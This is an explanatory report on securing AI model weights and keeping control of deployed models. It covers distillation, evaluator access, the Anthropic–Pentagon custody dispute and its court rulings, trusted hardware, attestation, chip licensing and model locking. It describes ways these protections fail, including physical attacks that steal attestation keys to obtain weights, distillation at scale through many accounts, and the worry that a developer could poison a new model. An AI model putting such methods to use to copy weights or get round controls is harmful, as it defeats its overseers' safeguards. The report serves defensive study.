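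Even this limit is too loose to protect an adapter. Half a percent of 1,000 GB a day is 5 GB, enough to carry out an 84 MB adapter in about 24 minutes. The method also covers only the model's answers, so a thief with another way to get data out of the data centre would avoid it.

### Borrowed accounts

Most people who want to misuse a hosted model do not need its weights. A customer's login or API key lets them use whatever that customer may use until the developer notices and cancels it. An employee's login can be much more useful, because it may lead to the weights. RAND lists several ways to obtain logins, including deception, password cracking and the use of exposed credentials. It also describes how attackers breached the password manager LastPass by first exploiting a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer. A fix for that flaw had been available for more than two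 years.

Anthropic's two-person rule protects well against a stolen employee login, because one account alone cannot authorise access to the weights. It does not prevent misuse of a customer's key, which has to work without anyone approving each request.

The damage from a stolen key depends on the safeguards around the account. Anthropic lets some users access models without the classifiers that normally restrict their output. Staff manually vet these users' information security, legitimacy and compliance with company policy. The security check matters because a thief who stole such a user's key would also get the less restricted model. A developer could also accept the key only from the customer's own network, which would be a kind of binding applied to the account instead of the weights.

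Checking that requests come from the right network with the right key would not stop the customer's own staff from misusing the model. An employee of a security firm could use an approved account to attack a competitor. The requests would pass both checks, and the work may look much like the firm's normal business. The developer's logs might help it investigate afterwards, but only if it has a reason to look.

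### Distillation

Anyone with an account can also save the model's answers and use them for distillation. RAND lists this as a way to attack a model, but its experts agreed that they were very uncertain about the feasibility of AI-specific attacks, including distillation.

Distillation does not recover the original weights. Some researchers have recovered small parts of a model through its interface, including the exact final layer. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries typically perform significantly worse than the original. A distilled model may still be good enough for someone who wants one skill. A narrow fine-tuned version is probably easier to imitate than the full model it was built on, because a few thousand examples may have been enough to create it.

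Defences against weight theft do little to prevent distillation. Suppose a distiller wants a million answers of 500 words each. At about six bytes a word, that is 3 GB of text, and 1,000 accounts asking ten questions a day would collect it in 100 days. A limit on outgoing data has to allow this traffic because answers are the service that customers pay for. Rinberg and colleagues' method would not raise an alarm either, because the model did produce every answer.

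Developers therefore have to look for suspicious accounts and patterns of questions, or make the answers less useful for training. Anthropic claims that its newer defences cut the data distillers collected by 90% to 99%, which would be a large improvement if true. If the cut applied equally to every account, a distiller would need 10 to 100 times as many accounts to collect the same amount of data. That would be expensive, but perhaps not for a company that would otherwise spend far more on research.

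Access to a safety-removed model would make distillation more dangerous. Someone who asks an ordinary model about weapons gets refusals, which are useless for learning the answers. A safety-removed model would give the answers, and a distiller could use them to train an open-weight model that no developer can switch off. Developers therefore have a reason to limit how many questions a person can ask a safety-removed model, even if that person cannot reach its weights.

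### Lending evaluators a model without safeguards

Outside evaluators are among the few people with a good reason to use a helpful-only model. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for these evaluators, each combining access to the model with information about it.

At the first level, AL1, or black-box access, evaluators send requests and read the answers. Even at this level, they can be given a helpful-only model, and the developer can switch off the classifiers that screen requests and answers. AL2, or grey-box access, also lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data and see some of its internal values, such as the probability it assigned to each token. AL3, or white-box access, gives them access to all of the model's activations and to the gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the result. They can also change the goal used in fine-tuning.

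None of these levels requires the developer to hand over the weights. Evaluators can do even white-box work through an interface to the developer's servers, or on site at the developer. Fine-tuning at AL2 then resembles the commercial fine-tuning service, except that the developer drops the usual filters on training data and expects some of the resulting versions to be dangerous.

Even when the developer keeps the weights, a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a real cyberattack, an example given by Charnock and colleagues. Deeper access also reveals more about how the model works. Token probabilities can expose details of its size and design, and gradients and activations may help someone reconstruct parts of it. Charnock and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements, records of what each evaluator did, and temporary accounts that close automatically, and they think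 such measures can probably keep the risks manageable.

The developer could also shorten the evaluation, leaving less time for misuse, but a rushed evaluator can miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for at least 20 business days in most cases. According to Charnock and colleagues, two outside groups, Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

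## Who controls a model that runs on a government's or customer's systems?

Some customers can't send their work to a developer's servers. Intelligence agencies keep classified documents on networks with no connection to the public internet, so a model that reads those documents has to run there. The developer then has less control over the model than it would if it hosted the model itself.

Control of a model consists of four powers: holding its file, changing it, seeing how people use it, and switching it off. A developer that runs a model on its own machines has all four, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight model, though only over their own copy. The agreements that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have made with the Pentagon seem to split these powers between the company and the Pentagon.

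Holding the model file matters most because anyone with an unprotected copy also has the other powers over the model. A contract can forbid the recipient to use those powers, but it can't take them away.

### Anthropic's models on classified networks

The most detailed public account of a model running on a government's or customer's systems comes from a lawsuit. In March 2026, after Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions on military use, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the evidence about Claude in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

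The Pentagon originally argued that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with the company, wrote a four-page memo warning that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned that the model could "drift", or get worse, as Anthropic introduced new data.

Anthropic replied with declarations from its chief science officer and from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. According to these declarations, Anthropic only provides the model to the Pentagon or to one of its main contractors. The deployed model can't change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or shut it down. The company also can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so it has to train a new model that completely replaces the old one.

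A replacement also needs the Pentagon's approval. The Pentagon and the cloud providers first test each new model by giving it prompts that imitate real tasks and comparing its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Anthropic responds to feedback but doesn't run or supervise the tests.

The company can see very little of what happens afterwards. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. Unlike the safeguards on the commercial version, this monitor can't block anything, and Anthropic can't read the scores or the prompts.

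Anthropic had an interest in proving that it lacked control, so its declarations would deserve some caution on their own. But the Pentagon had an even stronger interest in proving the opposite. It had access to the systems and was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious software, yet it presented no working back door, which would have been its best evidence. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he filed another declaration without that claim, and the government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

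This is good evidence that Anthropic has no remote off switch. It is weaker evidence about what the recipients can do with the file, because neither side had much reason to argue about that.

### Restrictions that Anthropic could not enforce

Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon's suppliers was less restrictive than its commercial terms. By January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found that these limits were only contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

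An analyst might ask Claude to match names across two lists of phone records. The request could look the same whether the records belonged to foreign agents or to millions of Americans. Claude usually can't check whose records they are, and under this arrangement nobody at Anthropic would see the request.

The dispute included an example of how a developer might learn how its model is being used. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's role in a military operation while talking to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic had put press articles in the record identifying the operation as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that January. Since Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts, the executive presumably heard about it from other people or the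 press. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

Michael also claimed that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the restrictions. He described this as an "approval role" in military decisions. If he remembered the meeting correctly, that was a large contractual demand, but it still relied on the Pentagon choosing to call. Anthropic couldn't have known if the Pentagon didn't call, and it couldn't have stopped the model.

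The behaviour that Anthropic trained into the weights remains after delivery. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its suppliers to make the model usable for public health work. Trained refusals need no connection to the developer, so they would also work on a classified network. But they are cruder than a contract, and whoever holds the weights can remove them.

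The agencies using Claude could switch it off themselves, and several did. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access at once, the Department of Homeland Security told staff to set up firewall blocks, and the Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave itself 180 days for the transition. Hegseth ordered Anthropic to keep providing its services during that period, but a static model would presumably have kept running for a while without the company's help. Anthropic would also have struggled to confirm afterwards that no copy remained.

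### OpenAI's and Google's arrangements

OpenAI describes a very different arrangement, in which its models for the Pentagon run only in the cloud and it operates the safeguards itself. It also says that it supplies no "guardrails off" models and puts no models on edge devices, which are computers at the place of use, such as one on board a drone. Unlike Anthropic's statements about Claude, OpenAI's claims haven't been through a lawsuit in which the other side had a reason to dispute them.

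If the description is accurate, Pentagon staff can use the model but don't have its weights. However, "cloud-only" describes how people reach a model and doesn't specify who owns the machines. If the servers belong to a cloud company, that company may be able to reach the weights. If they were in a government data centre, the government might also be able to reach the weights, and the arrangement would be closer to Anthropic's than it sounds.

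OpenAI's control of the safeguards is also hard to assess from outside. A filter has to read a request before it can block it, so its operator might be able to read requests too. But Claude Gov's monitor scores every prompt without letting the developer see the results, and OpenAI could similarly run a filter on a classified network where only the government can open the filter's logs. OpenAI would then control what the filter blocks without knowing much about how people use the model.

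In an internal memo that The Information published and the government later cited in court, Amodei called the safety layer in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater". The memo shows that another developer with experience of classified work doubted the safeguards. It isn't strong evidence that they fail, because Amodei was a competitor writing hours after the Pentagon had announced that it would cut ties with his company.

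Less is known about Google. According to press reports of an unpublished contract, the company agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. "Settings" could mean filters around the model, in which case the weights would stay the same and Google could reverse the change in minutes. It could also mean further training, which would create another altered version that someone would have to guard. Either way, Google might keep the weights but give up much of its control over how the model behaves.

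The table compares the three arrangements. "Sworn" means that the point comes from Anthropic's declarations, which the government did not rebut.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the file | The Pentagon or a main contractor receives the model (sworn). Which of them can copy the file is unknown. | The model stays in the cloud (company's claim). Who else can reach the weights is unknown. | Unknown |
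| Changing the model or its safeguards | Anthropic can only offer a new model, which the Pentagon must approve (sworn). Whether recipients may fine-tune is unknown. | OpenAI runs the safeguards and supplies no version without them (company's claim). | Google adjusts safety settings when the government asks (press reports). |
| Seeing how people use it | Anthropic sees neither prompts nor risk scores (sworn). | OpenAI may see some use through its safeguards (inference). | Unknown |
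| Switching it off | Anthropic cannot (sworn). The recipient can. | OpenAI could probably stop the service if it controls the servers (inference). Its contractual right to do so is unknown. | Unknown |

### Could the recipient move the model, and would the developer know?

Anthropic's sworn account describes nothing that would stop someone from copying Claude's weights to another machine. The obstacles would be the contract, the security of the network and the reluctance of whoever looks after the weights. That reluctance may be significant, because "the recipient" is several organisations. A military analyst who uses Claude through a contractor's software never touches the weights, and the contractor or the cloud provider might refuse an order to hand them over. The weights may also be encrypted, but that would help Anthropic only if the recipient couldn't decrypt them freely.

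Anthropic probably wouldn't know about the copy. It has no access to the original installation and wouldn't have access to the new one either. Copying the model also doesn't disturb the original, so someone would have to tell Anthropic about the move. An ordinary business customer, such as a bank that runs a closed model on its own servers, could at least agree to inspections. Inspections are much harder on a classified network. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, but the clearance only lets it support classified projects and doesn't permit it to search the computers they run on.

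Using the model for a different purpose would be even easier, because nobody has to move anything. The same copy of Claude, on the same approved machine, can switch from analysing foreign intelligence to analysing domestic records. Anthropic would be unlikely to notice, and the only technical obstacle would be the model refusing.

If OpenAI's description is right, the Pentagon couldn't easily move the model, because users would have no file to move. A cloud company with access to the weights might be able to copy them without OpenAI noticing. It is more likely that Pentagon staff would use an approved account for something OpenAI hadn't agreed to, and the safeguards would have to detect this from the requests alone. They would have the same problem with the phone records as Claude does, although filters that check many requests together might have a better chance of detecting a pattern.

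It is unknown whether the Pentagon could move Google's model file. If the press reports are right, it might not need to, because it could ask Google to relax the settings on the existing model. Google would know about that request, but it might not know what the Pentagon then did with the looser model.

### What the courts decided about control

Lin ruled on 27 August 2026, mostly in Anthropic's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She also found that Anthropic didn't meet the definition of a supply-chain risk in Section 3252, one of the two laws Hegseth had used. That law covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin read the law as aimed at covert acts, whereas Anthropic had stated its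 restrictions openly.

By then the government had narrowed its argument to future models. Its lawyers warned that Anthropic might "poison" a new version by hiding harmful behaviour in it. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each model and decides when to deploy it, and that many other software suppliers could also hide something in an update. The worry had some basis, because tests based on likely tasks could miss a behaviour that only a rare prompt triggers. But the government offered no evidence that its tests were inadequate, and no reason to think that Anthropic would try to poison a model.

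Lin also thought the government's conduct was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential. The day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

The other case went to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit and concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own contractors but objected to the use of a law that it said Congress had designed to stop intentional sabotage by hostile actors.

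The appeals court ruled against Anthropic on 25 September, by two votes to one. The 2018 Act is broader than Section 3252. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the Act applies to "any person" and covers not only sabotage but also the risk that someone will "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. The law doesn't require a bad motive, so what Katsas called the company's "noble intentions" made no difference. He considered the manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic does it deliberately and in public.

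The majority did not need to find that Anthropic could control Claude after delivery. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned that claim in this case as well. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory push updates to it. They also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had later resolved those problems.

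The undisputed account in California was that Anthropic can offer a replacement model, which has no effect until the Pentagon has tested and approved it, so "push updates" seems to overstate the company's power. Anthropic still has some influence, because a customer that wants newer models has to take them as the developer trained them and can't tell from the weights how they will behave. The two judges had already raised this concern at the May hearing, which Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* covered. Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable, and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

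The courts disagreed less about the technology than their results suggest. Neither found that Anthropic could access a deployed model. Lin applied a law that covers adversaries, while the appeals court applied one that covers any person, and the majority said that both rulings could stand. Lin's order is more useful on the facts about custody because she examined the declarations in detail and the government had a chance to dispute them.

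Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes her as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the Act's definition of a supply-chain risk. That would mean she agreed with the majority on its central point, which fits badly with her sharp criticism of Hegseth's decision at the hearing. The summary may have left out a "not".

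On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reports that the designation under the 2018 Act remains in force, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the one under Section 3252.

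### What the ruling could mean for binding

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could create a legal problem for developers that want to bind a model to particular machines. If training a model to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation, then adding a lock that stops it from running on an unapproved server probably does too. A lock arguably fits the law better than a refusal, because its whole purpose is to stop the model from working in certain circumstances. A remote off switch would be worse still, since it would give the developer exactly the power that Michael's memo warned about.

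This doesn't make such locks illegal. The Act lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier, but the Pentagon could also accept a lock, or even ask for one, to keep a foreign government from using a stolen copy of Claude. It would probably insist on deciding which machines to approve. A lock on those terms could protect the model from thieves, but it wouldn't stop the Pentagon from approving another machine for a purpose the developer had refused.

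## Can encryption and trusted hardware tie a model to approved machines?

A developer that has to hand over a model's file can encrypt it first, so that a copy is useless without the key. This protects the file on a disk or during a download, but not from the customer, who needs the key to run the model and could copy both the file and the key.

Hiding the key from the customer isn't enough either, because the customer, like a cloud host, may be able to read the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted numbers, would avoid this, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, considers it too immature for large models.

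*On-Device DNN Model Binding with TPM-Backed Selective Layer Encryption* (Bang and Lee, December 2025) describes a small prototype that encrypts the most important layers of ResNet-18, an image-recognition model. The key stays in a Raspberry Pi's trusted platform module, a component that uses keys without releasing them, so a copied file won't work on any other device. Loading the model took 127 milliseconds instead of 100, and it ran at normal speed afterwards. But without protected memory, anyone with full control of the Raspberry Pi could still read the decrypted layers while they were briefly in its memory, then save a version that needs no key.

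### Protected memory on processors and AI chips

A trusted execution environment addresses this weakness by shielding part of the machine from its operator. The hardware encrypts the memory, keeps the operating system and other programs from reading it, and disables debugging tools that could expose a running program. It also provides remote attestation, a signed report identifying the device and the software running on it. This reverses the iPhone's signature check, because the company verifies the machine before sending it the key.

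Early trusted hardware was too limited for large models. Systems such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed specially written software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* from MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk. Newer processors can protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs ordinary programs. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from the Stanford research group Hazy Research, says NVIDIA's H100 was the first graphics processor, the usual kind of AI chip, to offer similar protection.

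The AI chip depends on the server's main processor, which runs the program that handles the weights and sends work to the chip. Intel explains that the main processor's protected environment has to establish trust in the chip and manage the data passing between them. A flaw in either the processor or the chip can therefore expose the model.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a stricter design, in which only the AI chip can decrypt the weights and the main processor passes along data it can't read. If a chip has no protection of its own, the developer can extend the main processor's environment to cover it. They warn that this extension is "not airtight", because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted.

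Outsiders have trouble checking how well NVIDIA's protection works. Public specifications are lacking, so *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together the design of the H100 generation of chips from scattered sources. A developer that relies on these chips has to trust NVIDIA about much of how the protection works.

### How a developer could lend a model for 90 days

Suppose a developer lends a helpful-only model to a testing firm for 90 days, to run on one server in the firm's building. The steps below are based on NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, but the developer adds a list of approved devices, a 90-day limit and a daily renewal.

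The developer first builds the software that will run the model and computes a digest of it. It then encrypts the weights with a secret key, K, which stays on its own key server:

encrypted file = Encrypt(K; weights)

At this point the file is tied to the key but not to any machine. The developer can send it over an ordinary connection, because someone who copies it can't run it without K. They could still keep the copy in case K leaks, so the developer has to protect K for as long as the model would be worth stealing.

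The firm starts the software in a trusted execution environment on its server. The hardware measures the software as it loads, and the software creates a fresh pair of keys, whose private half never leaves protected memory. The developer's key server sends a nonce, and the firm's server replies with an attestation:

report = Sign(hardware key; device identity, software digests, nonce, public key)

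The attestation report ties a particular machine, its software and a public key to a single request. The digests change if the firm edits the software to save the weights to disk, and the nonce is wrong if the firm resends an old report.

The key server checks the signature, looks for the device on its list, compares the digests with the approved ones and confirms that the 90 days haven't passed. In NVIDIA's version, it also rejects unexpected firmware, disabled security features and revoked certificates. If everything is in order, it replies with:

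released key = Encrypt(public key; K)

Only the private key in protected memory can decrypt this message, so K is bound to the approved software on that server. The software decrypts the weights there and starts answering requests.

Without a list of specific devices, a key server could accept any machine of an approved type. The firm could then move the model to another server of that type, perhaps in another building, and still receive the key.

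The 90-day limit on the key server does not affect a model that is already running, so the developer writes the software to request permission every 24 hours and erase the key and weights if permission is not granted. This rule must be in the software that the hardware measures, or the firm could remove it. If the developer cancels the loan just after a renewal, the firm can keep using the model for at most 24 hours. A shorter interval would reduce that time, but a brief network fault could then interrupt the firm's work.

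### Failures at the developer's end

The developer's own mistakes can also undermine this arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the administrator's account on a cloud service. If the key server runs on that service, the attacker can change the key server's rules and decrypt the weights without using an approved machine. For particularly risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key server offline until a machine needs a key.

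The developer also has to remove a software version from its approved list if someone finds a flaw in it. Otherwise the testing firm could deliberately run the old version and exploit the flaw to get the weights.

Unencrypted copies of the model may also remain on the developer's machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying them once the encrypted version is ready, and they warn that an insecure backup can defeat the whole system. RAND recommends regular backups of model weights, so the developer has to encrypt each backup too.

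RAND's two highest security levels require the key to be generated inside the trusted execution environment and to stay there. The developer could also train the model in protected memory, so that its own staff never have direct access to the weights. That would protect a helpful-only snapshot from insiders, but it would make research harder, since staff often want to inspect or change the weights.

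### Sending filters along with the weights

Because the key server checks the software as well as the hardware, a developer can send external safeguards with the weights. In NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the model provider decides what goes into the protected virtual machine. The provider could include a filter, and a customer who removed it would change the digest and therefore not receive the key.

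Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) raises the related possibility that the software could in future run the model only after approval from a safety classifier. This could keep Fable and Mythos apart on a customer's server, which a check on the hardware alone couldn't do.

A developer could protect an adapter in the same way, by encrypting it and combining it with the base model only in protected memory. This would be especially useful when the base model is open-weight, because limits on outgoing data do little to protect an adapter.

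These measures still don't restrict the model to a particular purpose, because the testing firm's staff can send any request that the filters allow. In NVIDIA's design, the model provider doesn't see the customer's inputs or outputs, which NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the design presents as an advantage. The developer therefore has no logs to search for misuse and has to decide in advance what the software should block.

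### What changes on a network with no outside connection

A server on a classified network can't contact the developer every day, so the site needs its own key server and its own way to check attestations. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product for such sites, Trust Outpost, which stores local copies of the data needed to check a chip's software and certificates. These copies can go out of date, so if NVIDIA revokes a chip's certificate after a theft, the isolated site will keep accepting that chip until someone brings in an update.

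Control of the local key server is a harder problem. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if only software rules protect the key, anyone other than the model's owner who controls the server can decrypt the weights. The developer could put the key server in a trusted execution environment too, or seal the key so that only one machine running one version of the software can recover it. Fortanix, which sells this kind of system, claims that copying the disk or reinstalling old firmware won't get around the seal.

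The developer also has less control over when the loan ends. An isolated server has to use its own clock, which the customer might be able to set back unless the hardware protects it. The developer also can't cancel early without the customer's help. If the developer issues a one-year key and the customer breaks the agreement on day 10, the customer can keep using the model for another 355 days.

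A military customer may well prefer a long lease on an isolated network, since daily renewal would amount to the remote off switch that the Pentagon feared. A long lease would reduce that risk but leave the developer with little control until it ran out.

### Anthropic's design and Google's products

Anthropic published its own design in June 2025, describing it as early research. A small trusted program, the loader, would decrypt the weights and pass them to the AI chip. The rest of the server's software could send requests to the loader but couldn't read the weights. The loader would run only code that Anthropic's build system had signed after review by several engineers, making it much harder for one dishonest employee to run a program that copies the model.

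The design did not solve the problem Habryka raised about cloud hosts. Some AI chips did not yet fully support confidential computing, so Anthropic said it would rely on its compute providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines.

Google has gone further by putting its Gemini models on customers' premises. An August 2025 release of Google Distributed Cloud, Google's system for running cloud services in a customer's own building, included protection for both main processors and AI chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). For the connected version, Google Cloud requires a Dell server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips in an exact configuration. The customer gives Google the server's identification details, and a Google technician visits to install the software.

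Gemini then runs in protected virtual machines that stay constantly connected to Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the virtual machines shut down until it returns, so the customer effectively has a half-hour lease. This arrangement shows that a large developer is willing to sell a model on these terms and expects customers to accept them, but it doesn't prove that the weights are safe from a skilled customer.

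Google also offers Gemini for sites with no outside connection. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) reports that a hosting company, Cirrascale, began previewing such a server in April 2026. Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He also said that if someone tampers with the protection, the server shuts down, records a marker and must go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Customers can get a new version of Gemini through a brief private connection or by swapping the server.

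These are a seller's claims, and they don't explain where an isolated server gets the weights when it restarts, if they disappear whenever the power fails. Presumably the site keeps an encrypted copy and some way to unlock it. If so, security depends less on the weights disappearing than on how well the hardware protects the key. Google also relies on the contract. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* require customers to delete all copies of the software when their subscription ends.

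Other developers are adopting similar systems. Tech Edition's *Dell and NVIDIA build out on-premises stack for enterprise AI agents* reports that SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, plans to offer its latest models on customers' premises with NVIDIA's protection. The *Confidential Computing Primer* from the Canadian developer Cohere describes a company service that protects both the main processor and the AI chip and has Intel check the attestations.

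A check by an outside company can matter when the host is also a suspect. Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that customers of one of Google Cloud's protected services could use Intel's checks before releasing their keys. A developer renting those machines would no longer have to take Google's word that the machines were in the approved state. The developer would still have to trust Intel's hardware, and Google's staff would still have physical access to the machines.

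### Attacks by people with physical access

NVIDIA's design is meant to stop an administrator from reading a model's weights through a server's normal controls. It explicitly excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are clues, such as timing, that reveal what a processor is doing. It also doesn't protect against a dishonest key-server administrator or flaws in the software that runs the model.

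In September and October 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on protected server processors. KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed Battering RAM, and teams that included Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and TEE.fail. Each attack required placing a device between the processor and its memory.

| Attack | Hardware affected | Cost of equipment | What it exposed |
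|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel and AMD processors with DDR4 | About $50 | Protected data on Intel machines, and a way to defeat attestation on AMD machines |
| WireTap | Intel processors with DDR4 | About $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
| TEE.fail | Intel and AMD processors with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Keys that sign attestations, which the researchers also used to get around NVIDIA's protection |

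Intel and AMD replied that they hadn't designed their protections to stop physical attacks of this kind, and AMD said it didn't plan to release a fix for TEE.fail. That position is reasonable for a cloud company that guards its own buildings, but much less reassuring for a developer whose model is in someone else's building.

A stolen attestation key is especially damaging because it lets the attacker send the developer false reports. In the 90-day loan, the testing firm could falsely attest that the approved software was running in protected memory. The developer's key server would accept the report and send K to a program that saves the weights. Checking the device list wouldn't catch this, because the report would be signed with an approved device's key. The daily renewals could continue, so the developer might never find out. If it did, it could stop issuing keys to that server, but it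 couldn't get the weights back.

Google's certified server uses DDR5 memory and an attestation system based on Intel's SGX, so it is broadly the kind of machine that TEE.fail targets. The attack might not work on Google's product, since Google may have added other protections. Still, VentureBeat's statement that even physical possession doesn't give access to the model looks too strong, because NVIDIA's own design doesn't cover physical attacks. Driggers's tamper marker might help, but he didn't explain what kinds of tampering would trigger it.

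Physical access matters most when the safeguards are meant to restrain the customer. An attacker tampering with a server in a cloud company's data centre has to get past guards and cameras, or persuade an employee to help. A customer with the server in its own building decides who may enter the room, so it can work on the server for weeks without being seen. It can also buy a similar server to practise on.

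These attacks are harder than the low equipment prices suggest. The researchers were specialists, and an ordinary business would probably struggle to repeat their work on a server full of expensive AI chips. An intelligence agency or a large technology company could hire people with the right skills, and $1,000 is very little compared with the value of a leading model. Trusted hardware is therefore much better at stopping a customer's careless or dishonest administrator than a determined customer.

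According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels require a trusted execution environment with protection against physical attacks. The manufacturers' exclusions suggest that their current server processors do not meet this requirement. A developer could add tamper-detecting cases, cameras and surprise inspections, but the customer would have to agree to them, and an intelligence agency is unlikely to let the developer put cameras in its server room.

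### Licences built into AI chips

Some researchers want to put the check in the AI chip itself. In offline licensing, which RAND researchers set out in 2024, a chip would need a signed licence to do a certain amount of computing, and another licence once it had used up that amount. Someone could deliver the licence without connecting the chip to the internet, so the system could work on a classified network. Because the licence would limit computation instead of days, a customer couldn't extend it by setting back the clock.

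James Petrie and colleagues have proposed a more adaptable system called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a tamper-resistant case and check the chip's work against a set of rules, which authorised parties could update. A rule might allow a particular model to run only with its developer's permission.

Both systems were proposals when the researchers published them, and no AI chip on sale worked this way. They were meant mainly to help governments enforce rules on AI computing, so protecting one developer's model would be a secondary use. The case would also have to withstand a customer capable of an attack such as TEE.fail, and building such a case may be harder than designing the licence.

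Licensing a chip also doesn't necessarily restrict which models it can run. If the chip only counts computation, a customer with a valid licence can use it to run any weights, including stolen ones. To bind a model, the chip would need to identify it or block all weights without an approved signature. Identification could fail if someone changed the weights slightly, and blocking all unsigned weights would make the chip much less useful to researchers who train their own models.

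Even a perfect new chip wouldn't stop owners of existing chips from running unencrypted weights. Manufacturers can't add circuits to chips they have already sold. They could offer a weaker version of the check as a software update, but an owner who wanted to run a stolen model wouldn't install it. The H100 supports protected memory, but its owner can leave that mode off.

A thief wouldn't need many of these older chips. The 70-billion-weight model from earlier would fit on three H100s, so a small stock could keep a stolen copy running for years after new chips began to require licences. The largest models need more hardware, and older chips will eventually become too slow or break down. A chip-level check could make it harder to extract the weights from an approved machine, but until then it couldn't stop anyone from running a decrypted copy on older chips.

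## Can a model be built to fail without the right machine or key?

Model locking alters a model so that it works properly only with a secret key or on a chosen device, whereas trusted hardware leaves the model unchanged and protects the machine that runs it. Researchers designed many of these locks for phones, cameras and factory machines, whose protected memory is usually too small for a whole model. A developer could also lock a safety-removed model, hoping that anyone who stole the file would get only useless answers.

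### Scrambling the weights with a key

Alam, Saha and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-Lock*, replaced every weight in a model with a scrambled one:

locked weight = S(w XOR k)

Here w is the weight written as bits, and k is a key for that weight alone. XOR compares two strings of bits and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. S is a table that replaces each result with another string of bits. The researchers used the table from AES, a standard encryption method, which handles eight bits at a time. If eight bits of a weight are 01101001 and the matching key bits are 11001010, XOR gives 10100011, and the table turns that into 00001010. Someone with the key can recover the weight by using the table in reverse and then applying XOR with the same key.

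A single master key generates all the others, so the device has to store only that one. Alam and colleagues suggested keeping it in a trusted platform module and assumed that an attacker could not get it out.

Researchers locked three image classifiers with between 86,166 and 1,250,858 weights. The correct key restored the original accuracy. With 100 random wrong keys, the models did no better on average than guessing.

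They also tested an attacker who tries to repair the locked model by fine-tuning it on a tenth of the original training data. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing. The same attack on an earlier lock, HPNN, had reached 78.53% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes.

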